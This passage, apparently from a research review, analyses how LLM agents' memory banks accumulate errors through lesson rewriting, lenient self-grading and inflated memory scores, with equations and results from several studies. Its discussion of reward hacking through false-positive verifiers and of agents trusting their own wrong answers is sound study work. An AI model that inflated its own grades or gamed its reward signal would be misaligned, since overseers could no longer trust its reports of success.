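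### When rewriting damages correct memories

Some agents also repeatedly rewrite their lessons as new attempts come in, which can ruin a memory even when nothing in it was wrong at first. In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark that requires inferring rules from coloured grids. The model solved all of them without a memory. It then built a memory from the correct solutions to those puzzles, rewriting its lessons as it went, and afterwards failed on about half of them. Zhang's project page gives 54% as the failure rate in one place and as the remaining accuracy in another, so the exact loss is unclear.

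No grader could have prevented this, because the solutions were correct. The order in which the model processed the attempts also mattered. From the same attempts, the model produced the best memory when it summarised one type of task at a time, and the worst when it updated its lessons continuously, as a deployed agent would.

Zhang identifies three ways the rewriting goes wrong. The model merges attempts that have little in common, removes the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fits the lesson so closely to a few examples that it fails on slight variations. In one ScienceWorld memory, a lesson suggested using a lighter or an oven for tasks that involve changing a substance's state, although many such tasks require cooling. In another case, the task was to recolour the largest object in a grid. The lesson initially referred to size, but after 50 rounds it referred only to the maximum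 of some numeric attribute, so the agent could no longer tell from it what to measure.

According to Zhang, each rewrite is generated from the previous one, so specific details tend to drop out while the text remains fluent. The examples fit this explanation well but don't rule out others.

When Zhang's agent could choose what to store, it kept mostly raw attempts and wrote few lessons. At all four checkpoints, the agent did no better reading only the lessons than it did with no memory, while reading only the raw attempts preserved nearly all of the benefit. Here too the agent had been given correct solutions, which makes raw records look better than they would in a memory full of wrong answers marked correct.

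### When piling up lessons also fails

Song and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran several memory systems on a sequence of software-repair tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, and regularly tested them on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen ones. ReasoningBank and another system, Agent Workflow Memory, helped at first, but eventually the agent did worse with either of them than with no memory, on both sets of tasks. Their memory banks kept growing, and after 400 tasks ReasoningBank held 665 entries and Agent Workflow Memory held 270.

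Hippo held 83 entries at that point, and the agent solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones. A version of Hippo that only added lessons scored 14 and 16 points lower, respectively. Song and colleagues conclude that an agent has to consolidate its memory, but consolidation caused the damage in Zhang's experiments.

Much of the conflict disappears once we look at what each system does to its entries. When Hippo has a new lesson, it retrieves similar old ones and checks them for overlap and contradiction. It can add a new entry that states more clearly when the advice applies, and delete the entries it replaces. All other entries keep their original wording. Song and colleagues compared this with other ways of updating the memory on WebArena:

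| Way of updating | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Repeated rewriting | 54.6% |
| Adding only | 70.1% |
| Adding and deleting (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Repeated rewriting was harmful here too, and left the agent worse off than it was with no memory. The two studies differ on whether an agent can simply keep adding to its memory, but they tested this with different material. The systems that declined in the long software sequence were accumulating lessons, whereas Zhang recommends keeping raw attempts and deleting some of them. Neither study shows how a bank of raw attempts would have done on the 400 software tasks. Deletion also helped much less on WebArena than in the long sequence, so it may matter mainly once a bank has grown large.

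Hippo is also stricter than most systems about what counts as a success. A judge model assesses the reasoning as well as the outcome, and treats an attempt that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning as something to learn from. For example, if every Austrian customer had ordered exactly once, the query without `DISTINCT` would have returned the right number and matched the answer key. On WebArena, answers such as "N/A" sometimes counted as correct although the agent had not finished searching. When the researchers replaced the judge with plain success and failure labels, the success rate fell by 1.8% to 8.5%, depending on the website.

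Some of the benefit of making eight attempts requires no memory. On four of the WebArena sites, the agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight tries. Song and colleagues therefore argue that a memory system should have to outperform simple retries. Without labels, though, the agent would still need a grader to identify which of the eight answers was right.

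### Testing a lesson before storing it

The reviewers in Execute–Distill–Verify judge a lesson by reading it, whereas Anchor, a system from Yin and colleagues, tests how the lesson changes the agent's behaviour. After a task, the model picks out up to five important decisions, judges in hindsight whether each was good or bad, and writes a lesson about each one. Anchor then puts the model back in the same situation twice, once with the lesson and once without, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the available actions.

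If $P$ is the set of probabilities without the lesson, $P^m$ the set with it, and $\bar P$ their average, the size of the change is

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar P) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P^m \,\|\, \bar P),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. $M$ is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no action in common. A lesson from a good decision needs an $M$ of at least 0.05, and a lesson from a bad one needs at least 0.12. With only two possible actions, raising the probability of a good action from 50% to 80% gives about 0.07, which is enough. To reach 0.12, a correction would have to lower the probability of a bad action from 50% to about 13%.

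The change also has to go in the right direction. A lesson from a good decision must make that action more likely and make it the model's top choice, while a lesson from a bad decision must make the action less likely or make a different one the top choice. Among 2,785 candidate lessons on ALFWorld, most had almost no effect, and some made good actions less likely or bad ones more likely.

On new ALFWorld tasks, the agent succeeded 61.2% of the time without a memory and 73.4% when it stored every lesson. Testing only the size of the change raised this to 74.9%, and testing the direction as well raised it to 96.3%, with 41% fewer entries than storing every lesson. The best competing memory system reached 92.5%. On WebShop, Anchor scored 73.5 and the next-best system scored 62.7.

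The method needs a list of possible actions and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer. On ALFWorld, it compared only the first token of each action, so it could distinguish taking from heating but not taking a cup from taking a plate.

Anchor's direction test also depends on the model's own verdict on the original decision. If the model labels counting orders as a good way to count customers, it will write a lesson recommending that method. The lesson will make the faulty query more likely, as the test requires, so Anchor will store it.

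## Retrieving: how a stored mistake shapes new answers

A wrong episode has no effect until the agent retrieves it for a new task. The damage then depends on how often the agent retrieves the episode and how closely the agent follows it.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents with very different jobs, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

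- A medical-records agent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about a hospital database. It read four past attempts for each question, much like the text-to-SQL agent.
- A driving agent predicted a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 traffic scenes, with one past scene as a guide. A prediction succeeded if its average distance from the true path stayed below a threshold.
- An intrusion-detection agent read measurements of network traffic in 1,200 cases and named the type of attack, with three past cases as a guide.

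The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. For the medical-records agent, they compared the old and new code with a plagiarism detector.

This resemblance does not prove that the agent copied anything. Questions about Austrian and Norwegian customers need nearly the same query, so an agent with no memory would write similar code for both too. The driving agent's output similarity is even weaker evidence of copying, because the appendix defines it as closeness to the correct path, which measures accuracy. The researchers' other experiments are more informative because they change what the agent reads.

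### Four rules for adding to the bank

Each agent started with a small bank of 100 to 180 examples. The researchers then varied the rule for adding new attempts.

| What the agent added | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an LLM approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the ground truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

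Under the last rule, which the paper calls human evaluation, a program simulated the human by comparing each output with the correct one. For the driving and intrusion-detection agents, the LLM approval came from a model that judged the output. The medical-records agent had no separate judge and stored an attempt whenever it signalled that it had finished the task, which is a very crude self-grade.

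The medical-records and driving agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, and all three agents did best with the ground-truth filter. The differences for the intrusion-detection agent are small, and with 1,200 cases, chance could easily produce a gap of one percentage point.

With the LLM filter, the medical-records agent added 1,781 attempts but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of what it added was wrong. Its accuracy was still nearly twice as high as with the fixed bank. This may be because a program with a wrong result can still show which tables hold which data. The filter also excluded attempts that the agent never finished, and these may have done much of the damage when the agent stored everything. Xiong and colleagues do not test either explanation.

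The driving agent did better with the LLM filter than with no filter, but worse than when it added nothing to its memory. A lenient filter can therefore do better or worse than a small bank of good examples, and it is hard to predict which without testing the agent.

### Replacing the stored answers with correct ones

To isolate the effect of wrong answers, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a copy that saw only correct ones. For each new scene, the copy received the same retrieved scene as the original agent, but with the true path in place of the stored prediction. Any difference between the two therefore came from the stored answers, not the choice of scene.

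The twin did better almost immediately. When the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt that the LLM approved, the gap kept widening. With the ground-truth filter, the agent started behind its twin, gradually caught up, and slightly overtook it after about 2,000 scenes. The twins for the unfiltered and LLM-filtered banks performed about equally well, so which scenes the LLM had approved made little difference once the answers were correct.

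The widening gap has at least two possible causes, which the experiment does not separate. New mistakes may have entered the bank and produced more mistakes. The bank also grew, so the agent found closer matches and probably followed them more closely. That would make stored wrong answers more harmful even if their share of the bank stayed the same.

Stored errors can do harm even when the agent adds nothing to its memory. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the paths in the driving agent's initial memory bank, then kept the bank fixed. The agent's performance fell quickly within the first 500 scenes.

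### Deleting memories on a judge's advice

An agent could remove bad records from its memory by checking the results of using them. Xiong and colleagues let each agent delete a record after retrieving it several times if the resulting outputs scored poorly on average. The evaluator that approved new records also gave these scores.

| Agent | LLM judge, without → with deletion | Ground truth, without → with deletion |
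|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 31.4% → 32.0% | 38.9% → 42.7% |
| Driving | 37.0% → 34.0% | 50.9% → 51.8% |
| Intrusion detection | 60.7% → 53.1% | 63.3% → 67.7% |

With ground truth, deletion helped all three agents and allowed a much smaller bank. When the medical-records agent also deleted rarely used records, it reached 42.9% with 248 records, compared with 38.9% and 1,012 records without deletion.

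Deletion with the LLM judge lowered the intrusion-detection agent's score by 7.6 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues attribute such losses to the judge's limited knowledge of the task, which can lead it to misjudge outputs and remove useful examples.

The bank sizes also show that the judge approved more answers with deletion, even though the agent got fewer right. Without deletion, the judge approved 983 answers and the agent got about 728 right. With deletion, the judge approved at least 1,015 and the agent got only about 637 right. A plausible explanation is that deletion removed examples that led to answers the judge rejected and kept those that led to answers it approved, whether or not the answers were correct. This explanation is inferred from the totals, because the paper does not trace individual records.

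### What newer studies confirm

Xiong and colleagues repeated parts of the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw similar trends, but these are also 2024 models. Several later studies support the basic finding that agents copy bad memories. Zhu and colleagues saw this with faulty lessons, and Asadolahi and colleagues found that their text-to-SQL agent made more errors when more of the memories it retrieved were trusted but wrong.

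In *RoMeRL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted memories that had a normal title but an empty action field. When an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved one of these memories, it stored a new one whose action field was also empty.

None of these studies repeats the comparison of four storage rules, so the percentages in that table may not hold for current models. A stronger agent has fewer mistakes to store, and it may also be better at noticing a bad example.

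### How a high score gives a mistake more influence

Xiong's agents chose their memories by similarity. In other designs, the stored score also affects the choice, or the agent reads the score next to the old answer. Asadolahi and colleagues define the influence of memory $i$ as

$$\text{influence}(i) = \pi(i)\,\tau(Q_i),$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the probability of retrieving the memory and $\tau(Q_i)$ is the weight that the agent gives to a memory with score $Q_i$. Inflation can therefore act through two channels. In the *retrieval channel*, a higher score makes the agent retrieve a wrong memory more often. In the *trust channel*, the agent retrieves it equally often but gives it more weight.

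To work out the retrieval channel, they use softmax retrieval, in which the chance of choosing a memory is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the agent prefers high scores, and a lower temperature means a stronger preference. Suppose a bank holds $W$ wrong memories and $R$ right ones. The right ones have a score of 1, while the wrong ones have a score of 0 if the grader is honest and $b$ if it inflates them. Inflation then multiplies the wrong memories' share of retrievals by

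$$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\left(W + R\,e^{1/T}\right)}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}} \le e^{b/T}.$$

Take 10 wrong and 90 right memories, a temperature of 0.5 and an inflation of 1. With honest scores, each right memory has a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and each wrong one has a weight of 1. The wrong share is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 90 \times 7.39} \approx 1.5\%.$$

After inflation, all 100 memories have the same weight, so the wrong memories' share is 10%. The factor is 6.75, slightly below the bound of 7.39.

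The 10% is the wrong memories' share of the bank. The inflated scores no longer distinguish right memories from wrong ones, so the agent is in effect choosing at random. At a temperature of 0.25, the factor rises to about 49 because accurate scores would have reduced the wrong share to 0.2%, while the inflated share stays at 10%. Wrong memories would make up a larger share of retrievals than of the bank only if they scored higher than the right ones, which can happen when a grader uses a finer scale than pass and fail.

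The example also assumes that the grader passes every wrong answer. If it catches five of the ten, the wrong share rises to about 5.9%, four times the honest level.

The text-to-SQL agent retrieves by similarity alone, so only the trust channel applies to it. Suppose its planner gives queries marked as successes a weight of 0.6 and those marked as failures a weight of 0.2. Marking a wrong query as a success then triples its influence. If the bank holds 10 wrong and 90 right queries, all retrieved equally often, marking the 10 wrong ones as successes instead of failures raises their share of the total influence from 3.6% to 10%.

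The theorem assumes that the success label increases the planner's trust. The measured link between trusted wrong memories and errors is consistent with this, but a wrong query could mislead the planner even without a label. A cleaner test would keep the retrieved queries the same and change only their scores.

The theorem compares two fixed banks, one with honest scores and one with inflated scores. Inflation multiplies the exposure to wrong memories once. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this effect as compounding, but the calculation doesn't add new mistakes to the bank or increase the factor over time. That would require the agent to write its new answers back into memory.

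They also report that in banks where retrieval ranks memories by score, the wrong memories with the most inflated scores were reused most. The design almost guarantees this. A wrong memory has a true value of 0, so its inflation equals its score, and the agent retrieves high-scoring memories more often.

### Scores that change with use

A score can also change after the agent writes it. If a memory keeps leading to good answers, its score can rise, and if it leads to bad ones, its score can fall. A simple rule for this is

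$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward on the latest task that used the memory and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far the score moves towards it. With a rate of 0.3, a memory that starts at 0 and contributes to three successes (reward 1) goes to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66. A failure (reward 0) then lowers it to 0.46. After ten updates, less than 3% of the starting score remains, so accurate rewards could correct a memory that began with an inflated score.

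*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with a rate of 0.3. Its agent first finds memories similar enough to the new task, then selects a few of them, weighting similarity and the learned score equally. After the task, it updates the score of every memory it placed in the prompt.

Across five sets of tasks, including ALFWorld and work with databases and operating systems, the agent succeeded on 77.2% of tasks in the last of ten rounds, compared with 73.6% for the best competing memory system and 63.1% for the agent without memory. On one benchmark, weighting similarity and score equally worked better than using either alone.

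The learned scores had a correlation of 0.861 with task success. The success rate was 21.5% for memories in the lowest range of scores and 88.1% for those in the highest. But each score is a running average of past outcomes, so some correlation is built in. An easy task will raise the scores of all the memories the agent retrieves for it, even if the agent would have succeeded without them.

The rewards came from the environment. Zhang and colleagues describe them as execution success or a numerical score. In ALFWorld, for example, the simulator can check whether the agent has completed the chore. The correlation therefore shows that the rule can learn from real outcomes, but not that it would work with self-grades.

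What follows is an inference about that case, since Zhang and colleagues did not test it. Their convergence proof says that a score settles, on average, at the expected reward. It requires the evaluator to stay the same but does not require it to be right. If the agent makes errors on a share $e$ of the tasks that use a memory, and the grader has sensitivity $s$ and leniency $\ell$, the score will settle around

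$$Q = (1-e)\,s + e\,\ell = s - e\,(s-\ell).$$

With true rewards, the score of a memory that always leads to right answers would approach 1, and the score of one that always leads to wrong answers would approach 0. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and the leniency of 0.76 that Asadolahi and colleagues measured on SQL, the scores would approach 0.90 and 0.76. They would also keep fluctuating because each new reward is a pass or a fail. At a learning rate of 0.3, the standard deviation of the bad memory's score would be about 0.18, larger than the 0.14 gap between the two scores, so the agent would often rank the bad memory above the good one.

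Average leniency may understate the problem. If the misconception behind the query without `DISTINCT` also affects the grader, the grader may pass nearly every query copied from it. Reuse would then push the faulty query's score toward 1, while a correct query that the grader sometimes rejects would settle at 0.9.

Self-grading could also hide how rarely an agent succeeds. Zhang and colleagues avoided weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, because a success rate of about 4% gives the agent too few successes to learn from. A grader with leniency 0.31 and sensitivity 0.9 would pass about 33 out of 100 answers from such an agent, so the agent would appear to have enough successes, but about 30 of those would be wrong.

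Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MemRL is vulnerable to reward hacking if the verifier produces false positives, since high scores from false feedback can quickly spread faulty behaviour.

The agent also updates the scores of only the memories it retrieves. When Yang and colleagues ran MemRL on operating-system tasks, 47.8% of its memories still had their starting score at the end. If those starting scores had come from the agent's own grades, nearly half the memories would have kept them unchanged.

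### Useless memories that gain credit

Even an accurate reward can credit the wrong memory. If the text-to-SQL agent retrieves three good queries and one irrelevant query, and then answers correctly, the update rule applies the reward for the whole task to each retrieved memory, so the irrelevant query's score rises along with the others.

Yang and colleagues call this the *Memory-Reward Trap*. Their definition uses three success rates. Let $v_0$ be the success rate without the memory and $v_1$ the success rate with it, when everything else stays the same. Let $\mu$ be the success rate on the tasks for which the agent actually retrieves the memory. The memory is in the trap if

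$$v_1 \le v_0 < \mu.$$

For example, a memory may contribute nothing, with the agent succeeding 60% of the time across all tasks whether or not it uses the memory. But if the agent mostly retrieves it for easier tasks or alongside good examples, and succeeds on 80% of those tasks, the score will approach 0.8.

More data does not solve this. If the agent estimates the memory's value by averaging $n$ rewards, the expected squared error relative to $v_1$ is

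$$(\mu-v_1)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rewards. In the example, the first term is 0.04 however often the agent retrieves the memory. The second falls from 0.04 after four uses to 0.0004 after 400. The agent becomes more certain of a misleading number.

To test this, Yang and colleagues created the empty memories mentioned earlier by clearing the action fields of 10% of the memories from the first round of operating-system tasks. They then counted how often these memories received a positive update over ten rounds.

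| Method | Success in round 10 | Positive updates per empty entry | Empty entries in final bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with more exploration | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

More exploration gives rarely used memories a better chance of retrieval. This is a standard way to learn about neglected options, but here it roughly doubled the undeserved credit. The success rates are fairly close, so the updates are better evidence of the trap. The fall from 10% to about 1% in MemRL's bank is also less reassuring than it looks, because the share shrinks as the agent adds other memories.

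RoMeRL limits the number of memories that can receive credit. For each task, it keeps at most four: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the failure with the highest learned score, and the latest failure. A new memory replaces the old one in its slot and starts with the old one's score. RoMeRL averaged 0.753 over ten measures from three benchmarks, compared with 0.724 for MemRL. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still uses rewards for whole tasks, so it cannot fully separate one memory's contribution from another's.

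The rewards on the database and operating-system tasks came from the SQL engine's output and the system's final state. If the agent's own grades replaced them, I would expect two errors to combine. A memory could get credit for an answer it had not helped produce, and that answer could be wrong.

 This is an inference, as Yang and colleagues did not test self-grades.

The slot for the most efficient success would be especially vulnerable to mistakes, because an agent that skips a check often finishes in fewer steps. If the grader passed its wrong answer, that attempt could replace a slower, correct one and inherit the correct one's score. But a wrong memory would occupy only one slot, and a later attempt could replace it.

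### Credit passed back to earlier memories

MemRL updates only the memories that the agent retrieved for the current task, but those memories may derive from older ones, as the Norwegian query does from the Austrian query. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) records which memories the agent had retrieved when it created each new one, and uses the resulting family tree to pass part of each reward back to the older memories.

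For a retrieved memory $m$, MemQ first calculates an error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the current task, $m_{\text{new}}$ is the memory that the agent creates from it, and $\gamma$ determines how much the future value of that memory counts. The retrieved memory's score changes by $\alpha\delta$. An ancestor $d$ steps further back receives the same change multiplied by $(\gamma\lambda)^d$, where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the credit fades. A new memory starts with the average score of the memories that the agent retrieved to create it.

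Suppose the Austrian and Norwegian queries both have a score of 0.5. A manager now asks about Danish customers, and the agent retrieves only the Norwegian query. The new Danish query therefore also starts at 0.5. With a reward of 1, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.8$ and a learning rate of 0.2, the error is

$$\delta = 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.75.$$

The Norwegian query's score rises by 0.15, and the Austrian query's score rises by 0.06, although the agent did not retrieve it this time.

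MemQ's reward comes from the environment. Liao and colleagues report that, across five benchmarks of interaction, coding and other agent tasks, its average success rate on new tasks was 2.5 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. Tests on three benchmarks supported also giving credit to memories that the agent had not directly retrieved.

The family tree records every memory the agent retrieved, even those that didn't influence its answer. An irrelevant memory can therefore be recorded as an ancestor and get credit for later successes, much as in the Memory-Reward Trap.

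With self-grades, MemQ would probably spread a wrong verdict in both directions, though this too is an inference. If the Danish query counts orders instead of customers, a true reward of 0 would make the error −0.25 and lower the scores of the Norwegian and Austrian queries by 0.05 and 0.02. A false pass would raise them by 0.15 and 0.06. The inflated scores would then carry over to new memories before anyone had checked them.

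The same records could help with repairs. If a developer discovered that the Austrian query was wrong, they could use the family tree to find the Norwegian and Danish queries, which would stay in the bank if only the Austrian one were deleted.

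## Accumulation: where the loop settles

When an agent copies a wrong query, it stores the copy too, and later tasks may retrieve either one. Over hundreds of tasks, errors could fill the memory bank, or their share could level off. The outcome depends on how closely the agent follows its memory, what the grader accepts, and whether old records are ever removed.

### A model of the feedback

Asadolahi and colleagues describe the loop with two equations. The first gives the agent's error rate when a share $p$ of the trusted memories is wrong:

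$$e(p) = \min(1,\; e_0 + \kappa p).$$

Here $e_0$ is the error rate with a clean memory, and $\kappa$ is the coupling. The second is the one-shot corruption formula, with $e(p)$ as the error rate and the same leniency $\ell$ and sensitivity $s$ as before. The corruption from one round thus determines the error rate in the next, which determines the new corruption. On the text-to-SQL agent, the researchers measured a clean error rate of 0.32, a coupling of 0.38, a leniency of 0.76 and a sensitivity of 0.90. Starting from a clean bank, the equations give:

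| Round | Corruption before | Error rate | Corruption after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 43% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 47% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 48% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 49% | 0.45 |

After that, the corruption stays at about 0.45. A worse bank still causes more errors, but each increase is smaller than the one before.

The calculation replaces the whole bank in every round, but the text-to-SQL agent keeps everything it has written. Keeping old memories slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. Near the end point, the number of trusted memories would have to grow tenfold to close about three quarters of the remaining gap.

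In the agent's actual bank, 42% of the trusted memories were wrong, close to the prediction. Asadolahi and colleagues compare this with the 28% that the formula gives in the first round, before any feedback. They conclude that the loop compounds errors, and that the predicted corruption is 1.6 times what the grader's leniency alone would produce.

### Why the match is weak evidence

The observed corruption follows almost automatically from the agent's overall error rate. With self-graded memory, the agent got 46.0% of the questions wrong. The one-shot formula turns this into

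$$\frac{0.46 \times 0.76}{0.46 \times 0.76 + 0.54 \times 0.90} \approx 0.42,$$

exactly the observed value. Any account that gets the average error rate right will therefore also get the corruption right, whether or not it includes feedback.

The two equations also apply the coupling to a different share of memories than the one the researchers used to fit it. In the model, $p$ is the share of *trusted* memories that are wrong. The researchers fitted the coupling to the share of *all* retrieved memories that were both trusted and wrong, which averaged about 0.34. This share is lower than $p$ because the planner also receives memories marked as failures.

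The model is easy to adjust. If the agent's retrievals mirror the whole bank, a share $e\ell$ of them is trusted but wrong, so

$$e = e_0 + \kappa e \ell, \qquad e = \frac{e_0}{1-\kappa\ell} = \frac{0.32}{1 - 0.38 \times 0.76} \approx 0.45.$$

The corruption then settles at 0.41. This version fits slightly better, since the original implies an error rate of 49%. But a good fit at the average exposure is expected, because a fitted line always passes through the averages of its data. Neither version shows that wrong memories caused the errors.

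### Compared with what?

The 1.6-fold figure depends on 32% being the right error rate for an agent without feedback. An agent that never reads its memory has no feedback by definition, and Asadolahi and colleagues tested one. It got 47.6% of the questions wrong. With the same grader, the one-shot formula gives

$$\frac{0.476 \times 0.76}{0.476 \times 0.76 + 0.524 \times 0.90} \approx 0.43.$$

By this comparison, the feedback did not make the bank worse. The calculation assumes the grader would have been as lenient with this agent's answers, but the grader would have to be much less lenient to bring the corruption down to 0.28.

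The 32% is the error rate on questions for which the agent retrieved no trusted wrong memories, and these may be easier. Similar questions often concern the same database. If its column names are confusing, the agent is likely to get both the old questions and the new one wrong, even if it ignores the old queries.

This effect can be large. Suppose an agent ignores its memory and gets 20% of questions wrong on half of its databases and 70% wrong on the other half. For each question, it retrieves four past attempts from the same half as the question, and the grader passes 76% of the wrong ones. A regression like the researchers' would give a coupling of about 0.57, although the true coupling is zero. The agent's error rate would be 24% after clean retrievals, compared with 45% overall.

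To address this objection, the researchers divided the questions into BIRD's three difficulty levels and found a positive slope in each: 0.32 for simple questions, 0.40 for moderate ones and 0.34 for challenging ones. The overall slope therefore doesn't come only from differences between the levels. But the levels are coarse, and they rate a question's general difficulty, not how difficult a particular database is for a particular model. The invented example could occur entirely within the "simple" level.

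Another of their checks raises further doubt. Without running the agent again, they recalculated the coupling for different numbers of retrieved memories and got 0.15 for one, 0.22 for two, 0.38 for four and 0.44 for eight. They conclude that a corrupted bank does more harm when the agent retrieves more from it. But the agent had written all its answers after reading four memories, so half of the eight memories in the last calculation had never been in its prompt.

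If only the four memories in the prompt had affected the answer, adding four unread ones should have left the slope at about 0.38, assuming they vary as much as the others. The slope rose to 0.44, which suggests that wrong neighbours are partly a sign that the question is hard. The difference is small, though, and the paper gives no error margins for the slopes.

Some of the link is probably causal, because the agent became about three percentage points more accurate when the researchers relabelled suspect memories as failures. The right baseline for compounding may therefore lie between 32% and 47.6%. If a clean bank would reduce the error rate to 40%, for example, the one-shot corruption would be 0.36, and the feedback would have raised it by a factor of about 1.2.

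Asadolahi and colleagues also report that corruption rose during the run before it levelled off. Compounding could produce this pattern, but so could the order of the questions. To separate the two, they could grade the memory-free agent's answers in the same order and check whether the share of wrong passes also rises. A more direct test would be to keep the retrieved questions but replace their wrong answers with correct ones, as Xiong and colleagues did with the driving agent.

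### Can errors take over the whole bank?

The model has a more alarming prediction for agents that depend more heavily on their memory. The bank settles at an ordinary level of corruption as long as a small increase in one round leads to a smaller increase in the next. At the settling point $p^*$, with error rate $e^*$, the ratio of the second increase to the first is

$$\frac{\kappa\,\ell\,s}{\left(e^*(\ell - s) + s\right)^2}.$$

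For the text-to-SQL agent, this is about 0.38, which is coincidentally also the value of the coupling. According to Asadolahi and colleagues, the ratio exceeds 1 above some critical coupling, and the bank then moves towards full corruption.

Solving the published model's equations with the other measured values gives different results. The values in the table are calculated from the model, and nobody has measured agents at the other couplings.

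| Coupling | Error rate at the settling point | Corruption at the settling point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 39% | 0.35 |
| 0.38 (measured) | 49% | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 75% | 0.72 |
| 0.65 | 88% | 0.86 |
| 0.68 | 100% | 1.00 |

The bank becomes entirely wrong at a coupling of 0.68, when the ratio is still only about 0.81. The settling point never becomes unstable, but rises with the coupling until the error rate reaches its maximum, since 0.32 + 0.68 = 1. This happens only if the agent always errs when all of its trusted memories are wrong. The text-to-SQL agent erred only 61% of the time when all four retrieved memories were trusted and wrong.

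With a stricter grader, the model can have two stable outcomes. If the leniency is 0.3 and the coupling is 0.75, a bank whose share of wrong entries starts below 0.81 settles at 0.26, while one that starts above 0.81 becomes entirely wrong. A developer who checked only that a clean bank stayed fairly clean would miss the second outcome, which an agent might reach if it began with a run of very hard tasks.

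Both results apply to an agent that reads only trusted memories. In the adjusted version, the agent also sees memories marked as failures, and the stricter grader with a coupling of 0.75 leads to only one outcome, a corruption of about 0.19. Whether a bank can get stuck may therefore depend on the seemingly minor design choice of keeping failed attempts visible.

### One fact, asked 150 times

The feedback model describes an average over many different questions. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a much simpler case, in which an agent repeatedly answers the same question from a store of its own answers.

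The question concerned an invented company and one invented number, so the answer could not have come from a model's training data. The store began with ten records, some of which gave a false number that differed from the true one in a single digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight randomly chosen records, answered the question and added its answer to the store. It never deleted a record, and no grader screened its answers, which isolates copying from grading. In the feedback model, leniency and sensitivity are both 1, so every answer enters memory and the false share of new records equals the error rate.

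The researchers chose two runs as the extremes for one model. Both started with nine false records out of ten, and in each, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In the first run, the model's first answer was the true number. It gave that number in 148 of 150 answers, and the store ended 7% false. In the second run, which used a different company, the model's first answer was the false number. It never gave the true one, and the store ended 99% false.

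Most runs ended near one extreme or the other. Chen and colleagues ran five open-weight models on 44 invented topics each, with each store initially 90% false. Of the 220 stores, 173 ended more than half false, 39 ended at most 31% false, and eight fell in between. The average false share was 79%, but only 8% of the runs ended within ten percentage points of it.

The share of false records can't quite reach 100%, because the one true record from the start is never removed. After 150 false answers, 159 of the store's 160 records are false. The true answer also remains available to the model. In a separate test with stores that were 90% false, four models gave the true answer in only 13% to 23% of single attempts, but at least one of eight attempts was correct in 63% to 75% of cases.

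Even when only one in ten of the starting records was false, half of the stores ended mostly false in a test of one model on 20 topics. When 90% of the starting records were false, two larger but now older models also ended with mostly false stores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. The researchers had predicted that fewer than half of these runs would end that way.

### How copying decides the direction

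The central measurement is the *copy probability* $c(x)$, the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a share $x$ of the records it reads is false. Chen and colleagues obtained it by counting answers in the logs. If $f$ is the false share of a store with $n$ records, and $\bar c(f)$ is the copy probability averaged over random retrievals, then one more answer changes the false share on average by

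$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\bar c(f) - f}{n}.$$

The share of false records in the store tends to fall if the agent's rate of false answers is lower than that share, and to rise if it is higher. If the two are equal, the share moves only by chance, with no average drift.

But the average drift did not determine the outcome. For four of the five models, the average drift from a false share of 90% was downwards, yet most of their stores ended mostly false. Chance matters a great deal in a store of ten records, because a single answer can change the false share by nearly ten percentage points. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction of change by step 2 predicted the final outcome.

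Chen and colleagues could not fully explain why the runs split so early. Step size does not explain the early split, because a store could in principle still reach either extreme until step 49. Larger starting stores also reduced the spread of outcomes much less than the researchers expected. An eightfold increase reduced it by a factor of only 1.07, instead of 2.8.

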